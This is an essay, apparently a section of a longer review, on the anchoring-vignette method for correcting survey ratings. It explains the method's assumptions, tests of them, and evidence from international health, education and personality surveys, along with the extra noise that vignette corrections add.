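Dividing by the slope converts the c points into units of level. If c equals b × d, the two failures produce the same vignette scores and the same error.

Raters A and B from the earlier example show how much this can matter. The correction put A's answer at 0.75 and B's at 0.50. At least three explanations fit B's scores of 50 and 90 for the vignettes and 70 for the answer:

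| Explanation | B's offset and slope | Lower vignette | Higher vignette | Real level of B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 50 and 40 | 50 | 50 + 40 = 90 | (70 − 50) / 40 = 0.50 |
| B perceives both vignettes 0.25 too high | 40 and 40 | 40 + 40 × 0.25 = 50 | 40 + 40 × 1.25 = 90 | (70 − 40) / 40 = 0.75 |
| B adds 10 points to vignettes only | 40 and 40 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 40 + 40 + 10 = 90 | (70 − 40) / 40 = 0.75 |

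If B perceives the vignettes 0.25 higher than A does, B's answer is exactly as good as A's, and the correction created the whole gap between them. A researcher can't detect this difference in perception from B's scores. A third vignette wouldn't help if B perceived it 0.25 too high as well.

The threshold model has the same problem. Suppose that living in a certain country shifts people's thresholds by δ and their perception of a vignette by β. Peracchi and Rossetti show that the vignette ratings determine only

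(δ − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the random error. Thresholds that are half a unit lower have the same effect on the ratings as a perception that is half a unit higher. Vignette equivalence sets β to zero, so that the whole shift counts as a difference in thresholds. Response consistency then allows the researcher to apply these thresholds to the self-ratings.

Telling the explanations apart takes outside information, such as another measurement of the target item or respondents' accounts of what they had in mind. This is worth doing because the remedies differ. If people misperceive a vignette, the researcher has to rewrite the description. If they hold characters to a different standard, King and colleagues advise encouraging respondents to imagine someone who is just like themselves in every other way.

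A person may also misperceive only one vignette, which distorts the slope. If they perceive the higher vignette d units too high and the lower one correctly, the gap between their scores for the two vignettes grows to b × (1 + d), and the corrected score is level / (1 + d). If d is 0.25, a real level of 0.75 gets a corrected score of 0.60, while a level of 0 still gets 0.

### Random errors and shared errors

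Vignette equivalence allows raters to misperceive a vignette at random. Suppose 100 raters each perceive the vignettes too high or too low by about 0.25, independently. These errors largely cancel, and the average of their corrected scores will typically be off by only 0.025, because averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the number of raters. Random errors that change the distance between the vignettes cancel less completely, because the formula divides by that distance.

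If all 100 raters come from one country and perceive the vignettes 0.25 too high because of a poor translation, their average is off by 0.25. With 10,000 such raters, it would still be off by 0.25, but the smaller standard error would make the result look more reliable. An error that everyone in the study shares doesn't affect comparisons, because it moves all corrected scores by the same amount. Errors that one group makes and another doesn't are dangerous, especially when the study is meant to compare those groups.

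### When a flawed correction still helps

*Anchoring Vignettes* argues that the assumptions don't have to hold exactly. If DIF_s is the distortion in a person's self-rating and DIF_v is the distortion in their vignette ratings, the error is DIF_s without the correction and DIF_s − DIF_v with it. The same person with the same biases gives both ratings, so the difference should normally be closer to zero than DIF_s is.

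Suppose A's and B's answers are equally good, but the raw scores put B's 20 points ahead. If rater B perceives the vignettes 0.25 too high, the correction puts B's answer 0.25 behind, which is 10 points at a slope of 40. The error is half as large, but the comparison is still wrong and now favors A's answer.

B's vignette scores are 30 points higher than A's scores of 20 and 60. Of these 30 points, 20 come from scale use and 10 from misperception. In general, if two raters have the same slope, correcting them reduces the error as long as less than half of the difference between their vignette scores comes from a failed assumption. The argument in *Anchoring Vignettes* makes this likely for response consistency, because a person's habits probably affect both kinds of rating, but it is weaker for vignette equivalence. Someone who misunderstands what an annual check-up means for a character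 doesn't necessarily misjudge their own health.

### Tests that use only the ratings

The oldest test checks whether respondents put the vignettes in the intended order. If everyone perceives the vignettes alike, people should agree on the order apart from random error. King and colleagues also recommend checking whether the people who depart from the intended order share a trait, such as language or level of education, since random mistakes should not follow such a pattern.

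This test is easy to pass. Rater B orders both vignettes correctly despite perceiving each one 0.25 too high. Researchers often count ties as correct, so a person who gives every vignette the same score can also pass. People who understand the scale as intended may still fail because they swap two vignettes at random. There is no agreed pass mark, although Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues suggest that a rate of correct orderings below 80% is worrying and below 60% is dire.

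Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2009), in *Slipping Anchor?*, introduced a stricter test that compares the distances between vignettes. If two groups perceive every vignette at the same level, they must also perceive the same distance between any two of them. The researcher fixes one vignette at zero for everyone and estimates where people with characteristics X_i place each of the others:

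θ_ij = θ_j + λ_j × X_i

Under vignette equivalence, every λ_j is zero. The researcher fits the model with and without the λ_j terms and checks whether they improve the fit by more than chance would explain. In very large samples even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues also looked at the size of the differences.

The test can show that equivalence has failed, but it can't confirm that equivalence holds or identify the vignette at fault. Suppose one group perceives three vignettes at 0, 1 and 2, and another perceives them at 0.25, 1.25 and 2.25. When the researcher fixes the first vignette at zero, both groups are at 0, 1 and 2, and the test detects no difference. If the second group misperceives only the first vignette, its levels are 0.25, 1 and 2. The adjustment changes them to 0, 0.75 and 1.75, so the two vignettes that the group perceived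 correctly appear to be the faulty ones. The test also assumes response consistency and detects only errors related to characteristics that the survey recorded. On a slider where each rater has a personal slope, it needs at least three vignettes, because with two, any difference in the distance between them could be a difference in slope.

Peracchi and Rossetti test both assumptions at once. With three answer categories, one personal characteristic and one vignette, their model has 14 unknowns, but the ratings determine only eight quantities. The two assumptions, together with two conventions that fix the zero and the unit of the scale, reduce the unknowns to seven. Seven unknowns then have to account for eight quantities, which leaves one condition to check. The characteristic must widen or narrow the space between the two thresholds by the same proportion in self-ratings and vignette ratings.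 With two vignettes there are three conditions to check, and with three vignettes there are five.

A rejection does not show which assumption failed, and it may only mean that the model omits a relevant characteristic. More importantly, the test cannot detect a group that perceives all the vignettes too high by the same amount, because lower thresholds combined with a lower level of the group's own would produce exactly the same ratings. Greene and colleagues obtain separate tests for the two assumptions by using an exponential function in the equation for the first threshold instead of the standard model's straight line. But when a shift cannot be detected from the ratings, distinguishing the two failures depends entirely on the assumed shape of that equation, and researchers rarely have grounds to be sure of it.

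### Tests that use outside information

An objective measurement can reveal a person's thresholds without vignettes. If two groups walk equally fast but one reports more difficulty moving around, that group probably has a lower threshold for calling something a difficulty. The researcher can then compare these thresholds with the ones estimated from the vignettes, which should match if response consistency holds.

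In *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* (2013), Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues tested whether people apply the same thresholds to vignettes as to their own mobility and cognition. They timed people walking four metres, measured their grip strength, and tested their memory for words and digits. One model estimated the thresholds from the vignettes, another estimated them from self-ratings and these measurements, and a third forced the two sets of thresholds to be equal. If the third model fits much worse than the first two together, the thresholds differ.

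This logic requires the measurements to capture everything about the quality that varies with people's characteristics. A four-metre walk doesn't show whether someone's knees hurt on the stairs. If older people walk as fast as younger ones but have more trouble with stairs, they will correctly report more difficulty, but the test result will wrongly indicate a lower threshold. The test also depends on vignette equivalence, since a misunderstood vignette gives the wrong thresholds. For this reason, Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues compared the two sets of thresholds on a graph instead of using the formal version. They checked only whether the patterns were similar, because the position of one set relative to the other is unknown. A person who adds the same number of points to every vignette would pass such a comparison.

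Objective measurements are also least available where researchers need vignettes most. Greene and colleagues remark that a researcher who has such a measurement would do better to compare people on it directly. Still, a small study with expensive measurements can be useful for testing vignettes before they are used in a large survey that lacks those measurements.

Peracchi and Rossetti describe a test by Arie Kapteyn and colleagues that does not require a complete objective measurement. Respondents described their health in one interview, then in a later interview rated vignettes that matched their own descriptions.

 

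A person who uses the scale consistently should give a vignette describing their own situation the same rating they gave themselves, apart from random error. Testing this requires two rounds of interviews, and a consistent rater can still fail if the description leaves out something that affected their self-rating.

Researchers can also ask people to explain their ratings. During pretests in sub-Saharan Africa, King and colleagues considered using the ability to run 20 km as a sign of good health. In interviews, some people said that only someone odd, or perhaps mentally unwell, would think of going that far on foot, so they judged a 20 km runner less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km. The interviews explained this unexpected order, which a statistical test could at most have detected.

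Interviews can also uncover inconsistent scale use. For *Anchoring vignettes for health comparisons*, Au and Lorgelly (2014) followed an online survey with in-depth interviews about how people had rated the vignettes and themselves. According to Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues, some young respondents found it hard to imagine people their age having difficulty walking, which is a problem of perception. Others said they had a higher threshold for minor ailments than the average person, which suggests that they applied a different standard to themselves. The vignette scores alone could not have separated these two problems. But interviews usually cover few people, who may not know how they arrived at a rating, and the results don't include a number researchers could use to repair the correction.

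## Do those conditions hold when surveys test them?

Some of the best evidence for vignettes comes from eyesight, which people can rate themselves and researchers can also measure. King and colleagues ran surveys for the World Health Organization with 1,183 people in Slovakia (finished in December 2000) and 9,484 in China (finished in February 2001). Respondents rated how much difficulty they had recognising someone they knew across the road, from "none" to "extreme/cannot do". A random half also rated the eyesight of characters in eight vignettes. One character, Angela, needs glasses to read a newspaper but can recognise faces from 10 metres away. A random half also took an eye-chart test, in which they said which way each of a series of shrinking letter Es was facing.

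In the table below, higher numbers mean worse eyesight. The chart result is the distance from which a person with normal vision would see an object as well as the respondent does from six metres.

| | Slovakia | China | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye chart, in metres | 8.006 | 10.780 | −2.774 |
| Self-ratings, same thresholds for everyone | 0.660 | 0.673 | −0.013 |
| Self-ratings, corrected with vignettes | 0.286 | 0.749 | −0.463 |

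People in China had considerably worse vision on the eye chart than people in Slovakia, which King and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of glasses. The uncorrected self-ratings showed no difference because people in Slovakia had higher standards for their own eyesight and reported trouble sooner. The vignettes revealed these higher standards, and the corrected difference of −0.463 (standard error 0.053) agrees with the eye chart.

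This is a real but limited success. The chart and the statistical model use different units, so the study confirms the direction of the difference but not its size. It also compares only two countries, and because the uncorrected difference between them was close to zero, a random correction would have had an even chance of moving the ratings the right way.

Drinking is another favourable case. Arthur van Soest and colleagues (2011) surveyed Irish students about their drinking and could compare the students' ratings with an independent measure, the number of drinks they consumed. Menold, Biddle and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes*, list this study among those in which corrected ratings agreed better with an outside criterion. But Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues point out that few aspects of health can be counted so easily. The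 students also came from one country and read vignettes that stated how much each character drank, so they were unlikely to perceive the characters differently.

### How differently do people perceive the same vignette?

The early studies that Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues review looked only at the order in which people placed the vignettes, and all supported vignette equivalence. Bago d'Uva and colleagues then applied their stricter test, which compares the distances between vignettes, to vignettes about mobility and cognition in the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing. Equivalence failed for both. The survey covered one country, so faulty translation is an unlikely explanation.

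Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues ran a much larger test, combining World Health Organization surveys of 52,388 people in Ghana, India, South Africa, China, Brazil, Russia, Mexico, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands. The surveys had five vignettes for each of eight areas of health, and about a quarter of the respondents rated the vignettes for any one area.

Many respondents did not put the vignettes in the intended order, even though ties counted as correct. The share who did ranged from 44% for sleep to 70% for mobility. It was below 60% in 40 of the 80 combinations of country and area of health, and above 80% in only five. Both richer and poorer countries had the problem, with overall shares of 60% in the Netherlands and 59% in Ghana. In a separate survey of 4,528 people in the United States, the share ranged from 71% for sleep to 91% for memory. However, that survey had only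 three vignettes per area, which gave people fewer chances to swap two of them.

Equivalence failed the stricter test for all eight sets of vignettes in the international data and all five in the American data. Many of the differences were large. The next table shows estimates for the pain vignettes among men under 50 who had completed primary school. Each number is the perceived distance between a vignette and the one describing the worst pain, in standard deviations of the random error.

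| Country | Mildest pain | Second mildest | Middle | Second worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 3.50 | 2.38 | 1.53 | 0.74 |
| China | 3.80 | 2.40 | 2.30 | 1.78 |
| Russia | 4.51 | 2.74 | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| India | 2.16 | 1.40 | 1.21 | 0.57 |
| Mexico | 1.29 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

If people in all five countries perceived the vignettes alike, the numbers in each column would be the same. Instead, the distance between the mildest and the worst pain is more than three times as large in Russia as in Mexico.

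Mexico's low numbers may have other causes. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues suspect that some Mexican respondents misread the answer "extreme/cannot do" as "I cannot answer this question". Only 14% of Mexican respondents chose it for the vignette describing the worst pain, compared with 49% elsewhere. People who avoid one end of the scale have less room to separate the vignettes. The model also assumes the same amount of random error in every country, so if people in one country answered more erratically, it would estimate smaller distances there. Mexico's distances are all between about a quarter and two fifths of Ghana's, which is roughly the pattern erratic answers would produce.

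That explanation doesn't work for China. The distance to the mildest vignette is only 9% larger than in Ghana, but the distance to the second-worst one is more than twice as large. Chinese respondents also perceived the middle vignette as almost as mild as the second mildest, while Ghanaian respondents placed the two 0.85 apart. The middle vignette describes pain from too much computer use. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues suggest this may mean something different in an economy where computer work is rare, but their data can't confirm that the wording caused the difference.

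Country made the largest difference in every area of health. Age, sex and education also mattered, but not consistently. For example, women and men perceived the pain vignettes differently but not the mobility vignettes. In the American survey, white men under 60 without a degree perceived the mildest pain as 2.56 units from the worst, compared with 3.65 for those with a graduate degree. Black and Hispanic respondents perceived a smaller distance than white respondents with the same education.

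A few pairs of countries did pass the test, such as Ghana and South Africa for mobility, and France and the Netherlands for sleep and self-care. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues mention a similar result by Luisa Corrado and Melvyn Weeks, who tested vignettes about life satisfaction in 11 European countries. Equivalence failed for the 11 together, but people within some small groups of countries seemed to understand the vignettes the same way. A researcher comparing two countries therefore has reason to test that pair, whatever the result for a larger group.

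### Is agreement better within one country?

Hirve and colleagues used data from the World Health Organization's study on ageing, covering people aged 50 and over at eight mostly rural sites in Africa and Asia. Participants rated vignettes about difficulty with moving around, vigorous activity, memory and learning. Equivalence between countries failed for all four questions. For mobility, however, the estimated positions of the vignettes looked similar on a graph, so the differences were probably small. People in Tanzania and India placed the memory and learning vignettes noticeably closer together than people at the other sites did.

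The team then tested whether people of different age, sex and education at the same site perceived the vignettes alike. These are the results for the question about moving around:

| Site | People who rated the vignettes | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 105 | 0.831 |
| Ghana | 148 | 0.186 |
| Kenya | 213 | 0.731 |
| Bangladesh | 1,003 | below 0.001 |
| India | 1,307 | 0.735 |
| Tanzania | 1,412 | 0.002 |
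| Vietnam | 2,217 | below 0.001 |
| Indonesia | 2,970 | below 0.001 |

A small p-value means that differences this large would rarely arise by chance if all groups perceived the vignettes alike. Hirve and colleagues conclude that equivalence held in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and India. But the samples from Ghana, Kenya and South Africa were by far the smallest, and a test on 105 people can easily miss a difference that would show up among 2,000. India is the only site with a large sample where equivalence held for all four questions. In Tanzania, with 1,152 respondents, it held for memory and learning but not for mobility.

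Passing this test also doesn't mean that people understood the vignettes as the researchers intended. On average, people in India rated the vignette with the worst memory slightly below the second-worst, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Men and women, and people of different ages and levels of education, agreed about the vignettes. That agreement is enough to compare these groups within India, but not to compare people in India with people in Ghana.

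### Do people rate characters as they rate themselves?

There is less evidence on response consistency, and it is more mixed. Most tests compare thresholds from the vignettes with thresholds estimated from objective measurements.

In the English study, Bago d'Uva and colleagues rejected response consistency for both mobility and cognition when they required the two sets of thresholds to match. A test with a less demanding assumption still rejected it for mobility but not for cognition.

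Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They used eye tests, timed walks and similar measurements from nationally representative surveys in China, Ghana, India, Mexico, Russia and South Africa. When they plotted all six countries together, the two sets of thresholds followed almost the same pattern for both distance vision and mobility. The match varied by country, and for vision it was nearly perfect in India and clearly poor in Russia, though Russia's thresholds for mobility matched well.

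Hirve and colleagues used different samples from the same World Health Organization study and rejected response consistency at all three sites that had objective measurements. The samples were small: 148 people in Ghana, 105 in South Africa and 40 in India for the mobility test, and 110 to 151 per site for the cognition test.

The studies may disagree partly because their tests differed in strictness. Hirve and colleagues required the two sets of thresholds to be identical, while Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues only compared their patterns. When Hirve and colleagues also compared the patterns, they found them moderately similar in India for moving around and for learning, but still markedly different in Ghana and South Africa. Strictness therefore can't explain all of the disagreement, and incomplete measurements of mobility may also contribute.

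Menold and colleagues found signs of limited consistency among refugees in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, 183 of whom answered in English and 121 in Arabic. Seven questions asked how health services had treated them, on matters such as waiting times, respect and cleanliness. The thresholds estimated from the vignettes were related to people's ratings of their own experiences for only two of the seven, cleanliness and clear communication. People may have used the scale differently for the characters than for themselves. But each person rated only one of five sets of vignettes, so each set had only about 50 or 60 raters, and the team could have missed a real relationship.

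Vignette equivalence fails more often than response consistency. Every comparison across many countries rejected vignette equivalence, and it also failed between social groups in England, the United States and several of the sites in Africa and Asia. Response consistency passed some tests and failed others. Its better record doesn't make it a safe assumption, because researchers have tested it on fewer people and topics.

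### Can better vignettes solve the problem?

Defenders of the method can attribute these failures to particular vignettes. King and colleagues argue that researchers can help both assumptions hold, because they write the vignettes and can test them in interviews before a survey begins. On this view, a failed test is a reason to rewrite the vignettes and try again.

Much in the World Health Organization's vignettes could be rewritten. Four vignettes about eyesight mention reading, for example of newspapers, which is a poor guide to vision where many people can't read. Others mention suicide, obesity, hospital admissions or strokes, which may have different associations in different cultures. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues think simple translation errors are unlikely to be the main cause, because the organisation translated its surveys carefully. But a correct translation can still change the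 meaning. They cite research in which Vietnamese speakers took "nursing home" to mean a luxurious resort.

Unlike the distance test, counting how often respondents swap vignettes can show which ones are faulty. In the self-care set, 36% of respondents swapped the third and fourth vignettes, while fewer than 10% swapped any other neighbouring pair. Rewriting the third or fourth could improve the set considerably.

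Adding detail to vignettes can make response consistency worse, even though it leaves less for readers to fill in. Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) found this in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, when they developed vignettes about quality of life for patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis. They replaced vague phrases such as "severe impairment" with the effects on daily life and stated how long each problem lasted, for example three days in four weeks. To encourage participants to identify with the characters, they gave each character the participant's own sex and diagnosis, left out the character's age and asked participants to judge the characters by the same standards as themselves.

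The team tested the vignettes on seven healthy people and ten patients, who found them clear. Most could imagine themselves in the character's place, but those who had never experienced a particular problem found it harder to empathise and were less likely to use the response options as they would for themselves. Topp and colleagues conclude that the two assumptions partly trade off against each other, because a precise description helps everyone picture the same situation but also makes it more obvious that the character is someone else. This is plausible, but it is based on interviews with 17 people, and the study didn't measure the size of the effect. In the main study, which followed 100 patients over several months, patients often rated the same vignette differently the second time, so random error was a problem even for these carefully written vignettes.

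The kind of detail in a vignette probably matters too. In *In Pursuit of Anchoring Vignettes That Work*, Grol-Prokopczyk (2018) tested whether naming illnesses or medical procedures makes vignettes better or worse, using 2,550 people in the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study. One set of vignettes named no specific conditions or procedures, while another referred to heart disease. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, the 2026 Swedish study, cites her work for the conclusion that general vignettes are less likely to violate either assumption. Its own vignettes therefore describe tiredness, pain and enjoyment of life without naming a disease. Such vignettes can still follow the advice to be concrete, for example by saying how often someone is in pain, without mentioning a diagnosis that readers associate with different things.

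Matching the characters to the respondents is a common way to encourage response consistency, but Grol-Prokopczyk (2014), in *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies*, reports that it sometimes seems not to work and sometimes makes the results hard to interpret. Pictures may help people apply the same standards to characters as to themselves, but Hu and colleagues found that it was still difficult to get different groups to interpret a vignette the same way, whether it used pictures or text.

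Better wording can probably reduce these failures, especially where a vignette contains an obvious cultural reference. None of these studies shows that it can eliminate the failures when a survey compares very different countries. People ordered the reworded American vignettes more reliably, but the vignettes still failed the distance test between groups in a single country.

### Were the corrected ratings closer to the truth?

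The *Anchoring Vignettes* FAQ offers another defence, that even a flawed correction should usually leave less error than no correction. The vision study in Slovakia and China and the drinking study in Ireland both support this, because the corrected ratings agreed better with an independent measure than the uncorrected ones did.

Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues repeated the comparison for eyesight with six countries instead of two. They ranked people aged 50 and over by an eye test, by their own ratings, and by their ratings corrected with vignettes.

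| Rank | Eye test | Uncorrected ratings | Corrected ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Ghana | China | China |
| 2 | South Africa | Mexico | Mexico |
| 3 | China | Russia | Russia |
| 4 | Russia | South Africa | South Africa |
| 5 | India | Ghana | Ghana |
| 6 (worst) | Mexico | India | India |

The correction left the ranking of the six countries unchanged, and that ranking is far from the ranking by eye test. Only six of the 15 pairs of countries are in the same order in both rankings, fewer than the seven or eight that guessing would get right on average. For mobility, too, the correction didn't change the ranking, which was far from the ranking by objective measurements.

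Rankings don't show distances, so the correction may have moved some countries closer to or further from their true positions without changing the order. The eye test is also an incomplete measure of how well people see in daily life. Still, the ranking is a fair test of what the method is supposed to do, and the vignettes would not have helped a researcher find out which country had the best eyesight.

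The refugee study shows a different kind of benefit. Menold and colleagues had no independent measure of how health services had treated people. They tested whether the seven questions worked the same way in English and Arabic, using three increasingly strict conditions. All the questions must reflect one underlying quality in both languages, each question must be as strongly related to that quality in one language as in the other, and people with the same underlying level must give the same average answer to each question in either language.

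The uncorrected answers failed all three conditions. The researchers then recoded each person's answers by their position among the vignettes. About 30% of respondents had put vignettes in the wrong order, so each of them had a range of possible positions, and the researchers had to choose one. With the lowest position, the answers met the first two conditions and came close to meeting the third. Using the highest brought no improvement. The threshold model clearly met only the first condition under one method of estimation, but met all three under another. Adjusting for age, sex, education and health insurance without vignettes didn't solve the problem.

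These results are encouraging but fragile because they depend on technical choices with no obvious right answer. The corrected analyses also included fewer people (198 for the recode instead of 236), which makes a poor fit harder to detect. English and Arabic speakers gave the vignettes similar average ratings, so the improvement probably didn't come from removing a general tendency of one language group to give higher scores. It may have come from differences between individuals, or between answers to different questions. Menold and colleagues describe similarly mixed results from PISA, the international survey of school students, where vignettes made answers more comparable for some topics but not others.

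Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues provisionally advise against correcting ratings when a test finds substantial violations of the conditions. They argue that the errors in uncorrected ratings are easier to understand. For example, someone who knows both English and Spanish may be able to say how "fair" differs from "regular", and so guess which group's health looks worse than it is. If the groups understood the vignettes differently, the error left after correction could go in either direction, and the direction would be hard to guess.

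This advice is reasonable for comparing ten very different countries, but following it can hide real differences. The vignettes about distance vision were among those that failed the equivalence test in the international data, which included China. A researcher who rejected vignettes for that reason in the earlier study would have reported that people in Slovakia and China see equally well, although the eye chart showed a considerable difference.

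## How much noise and effort do vignettes add?

People's ratings of the same vignette vary from one occasion to the next, so a correction can make scores worse even when both of the method's assumptions hold. Topp and colleagues asked 93 patients to rate the same 16 vignettes twice, three to six months apart, and converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. The average score did not change significantly for 13 of the vignettes, but the change for individual patients had a standard deviation of 16 to 28 points, depending on the vignette. If the errors in the two ratings were independent and equal in size, a single rating was typically off by about 12 to 20 points. Some of the change may have come from patients whose use of the scale had shifted, but any random error in a vignette rating carries over into every score corrected with it.

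### How many vignettes does it take to break even?

The simplest correction assumes that raters differ only in their offsets. Rater i's score for an item is then

score = level + o_i + random error

where the level is the score an average rater would give, and the offset o_i is positive for someone who scores higher than average. The rater also scores J vignettes. The researcher takes each vignette score, subtracts the average that all raters gave that vignette, and averages the J differences. The result is an estimate of the rater's offset:

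d_i = o_i + mean of J random errors

Let T be the variance of the offsets among raters, and S the variance of the random error in one vignette rating. If the errors are independent, their mean has a variance of S/J. Subtracting d_i from the rater's score removes the offset but adds this mean error, so S/J replaces T in the variance of the score. The correction therefore helps only if

T > S/J, which is the same as J > S/T

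Suppose that on a slider from 0 to 100, offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and the random error in a vignette rating has a standard deviation of 20. Then T is 100, S is 400, and the correction needs more than four vignettes to remove more error than it adds. Using only one vignette would replace a typical error of 10 points with one of 20.

The researcher can avoid this by subtracting only a fraction k of the estimated offset. The remaining error then has a variance of

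(1 − k)² × T + k² × S/J

which is smallest when

k = T / (T + S/J)

At this value the remaining variance is (1 − k) × T, which is always less than T. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an unreliable estimate towards the average. In the example, it leaves these typical errors, in points:

| Vignettes | No correction | Full correction | Best k | Shrunken correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
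| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.20 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 14.1 | 0.33 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 10 | 7.1 | 0.67 | 5.8 |
| 16 | 10 | 5 | 0.80 | 4.5 |

The researcher has to estimate T and S, but k doesn't need to be exact, because any value between zero and twice the best one reduces the error on average. The correction can still make an individual rater's scores less accurate, for example if someone with no offset happened to score the vignettes high.

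Shrinkage also leaves part of any real difference between groups uncorrected. If raters in one country score 10 points higher than raters in another, shrinking their estimates towards the overall average with k = 0.5 removes only five of those points. Shrinking each rater's estimate towards their own country's average solves this if each country has enough raters.

*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) provides realistic values for offsets and random error. In the study, 3,358 people in the United States used sliders from 0 to 100 to answer 18 calibration questions, nine of them vignettes and nine about pictures, such as how dark a circle looked. Offsets had a standard deviation of 7.9 points. Random error had a standard deviation of nearly 18 points, combining about 7 from perceiving the question and 16 from reporting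 an answer. By these figures, an offset correction based on five questions adds as much error as it removes. With three questions, full correction would increase the typical error from 7.9 to about 10 points, while a correction shrunk toward zero would reduce it to about 6.

Offsets also change over time. When 2,472 of these people answered the questions again, typically seven weeks later, about 55% of the variance in offsets had persisted, so an old offset contains a temporary part that no longer applies. A researcher who subtracted the old offset in full would need more than 40 questions to break even.

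### Why is the slope harder to correct?

Estimating a rater's slope takes vignettes at different levels, and the variance of the estimate is

S / Σ(θ_j − θ̄)²

where θ_j is the level of vignette j and θ̄ the average level. If half the vignettes are at 30 and half at 70, each is 20 points from the average. With a random error of 20 points, the variance is then 400 / (400 × J), or 1/J. In the sample that Benjamin and colleagues studied, 95% of slopes were between 0.4 and 1.6, which corresponds to a variance of about 0.09. It would take about 11 vignettes before the error in the estimated slopes was as small as the real differences between people, compared with four for the offsets in the earlier example.

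Correcting for slope also means dividing by an uncertain estimate. Suppose a rater with a slope of 0.5 scores an answer 20 points above the middle of the scale. Dividing by the true slope puts the answer 40 points above the middle. If the estimated slope is 0.25, the corrected score is 80 points above the middle, which is beyond the end of the scale. If the estimate is 0.75, the corrected score is about 27 points above the middle. Errors of the same size in either direction don't cancel out, so the corrected scores are biased as well as noisy.

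Even with 18 questions, the slopes that Benjamin and colleagues estimated had an average standard error of 0.27, almost as large as the real differences in slope between people. They conclude that correcting individuals is "unlikely to be fruitful" and instead estimate corrected averages, variances and correlations for the whole sample. They tested this by comparing people's ratings of their own height on the 0–100 scale with their height in feet and inches. The correction raised the standardised regression coefficient from 0.49 to 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of that increase comes from removing random error rather than differences in scale use. They object to correcting individuals mainly because it requires dividing by a noisy slope, so the objection applies less to a shrunken offset correction.

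### Ties and misordered vignettes

Random error also makes raters put vignettes in the wrong order. If a rater perceives two vignettes as 40 points apart and each score has a random error of 20 points, the rater will reverse them about 8% of the time. If the vignettes are only 20 points apart, this rises to 24%.

*Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* (Weiss and Roberts, 2018) shows how common ties and misorderings can be. In the study, 423 young people in Rwanda and 143 in the Philippines rated three characters for each of five personality traits on a five-point scale. The table gives the percentage of participants who ordered the characters as intended, tied at least two, or misordered them.

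| Trait | Rwanda: intended / tied / misordered | Philippines: intended / tied / misordered |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 66 / 30 / 4 | 72 / 18 / 10 |
| Agreeableness | 61 / 33 / 6 | 52 / 43 / 5 |
| Extraversion | 47 / 44 / 8 | 56 / 34 / 10 |
| Neuroticism | 42 / 43 / 15 | 37 / 45 / 18 |
| Openness | 26 / 51 / 23 | 49 / 41 / 10 |

The team had already excluded 19% of the original participants in Rwanda and 29% in the Philippines, mostly for missing answers but also for consistently misordering vignettes. Some of the remaining misordering may be due to the vignette descriptions. The character with medium openness has an active imagination but prefers routine work, so a participant who judges openness mainly by imagination could reasonably rate her as very open.

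A tie isn't necessarily a mistake either. *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports* (He, Buchholz and Klieme, 2017) gives the example of someone who thinks that running 2 km a day already makes a person active. This respondent would give the top rating to people who run 5, 10 and 15 km, despite knowing that the three differ.

Misordering is harder to defend, and it is more common in some groups than in others. He and colleagues analysed answers from 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions in the 2012 PISA survey. They found that misordering was related to lower socioeconomic status and lower cognitive sophistication, as measured by mathematics scores. In interviews with 15-year-olds, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) traced ties and misordering to unfamiliarity with the format, different readings of the content, and differences in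 how students process information. Shorter sentences and a practice vignette might help with the unfamiliarity and the processing differences.

### Can the correction make data look better than they are?

Researchers often judge a correction by whether a person's answers to related questions become more consistent. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is 0 when the answers are unrelated and approaches 1 when they rise and fall together. Consistency is a poor test if the researcher corrects all the answers with the same vignettes.

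Suppose each person gives ten answers that are random numbers with a variance of 400. The researcher subtracts the same estimated offset from all ten, and this estimate is pure noise with a variance of 100. Someone who happened to score the vignettes low gets higher corrected scores on all ten questions. Any two corrected answers then correlate at 100 / (400 + 100) = 0.2, and Cronbach's alpha rises from 0 to 0.71, although the original answers are random.

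von Davier, Shin and colleagues (2018) examined this problem in *The Effects of Vignette Scoring on Reliability and Validity of Self-Reports*. Combining mathematical derivations with data, von Davier and colleagues found that recoding answers by their position among the vignettes increases alpha and the correlations between corrected answers whether or not the method's assumptions hold. The increase appeared even for independent random numbers.

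This casts doubt on the main result of the personality study. Weiss and Roberts treated misordered vignettes as ties and gave everyone with a range of possible positions the lowest one. The estimated reliability of the agreeableness scale in Rwanda then rose from 0.32 to 0.87, and all ten scales reached at least 0.80. They used a different measure of reliability, omega, which also depends on how strongly the answers correlate with each other. If the agreeableness scale had become that much more reliable, its correlations with other things should have increased by up to two thirds. Instead, the correlations of the five traits with life satisfaction hardly changed, and those with harmful behaviour at school or work became weaker. The higher reliability isn't evidence that the correction worked. These correlations don't prove that it failed, though, because the uncorrected ones may have been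 too high if people used the response scale in similar ways for both questionnaires.

In a study by He and colleagues, correlations were weaker after correction, which seems to contradict von Davier and colleagues. But He and colleagues correlated corrected ratings of teachers with uncorrected answers to other questions, so the two sets of responses didn't share the vignettes' noise.

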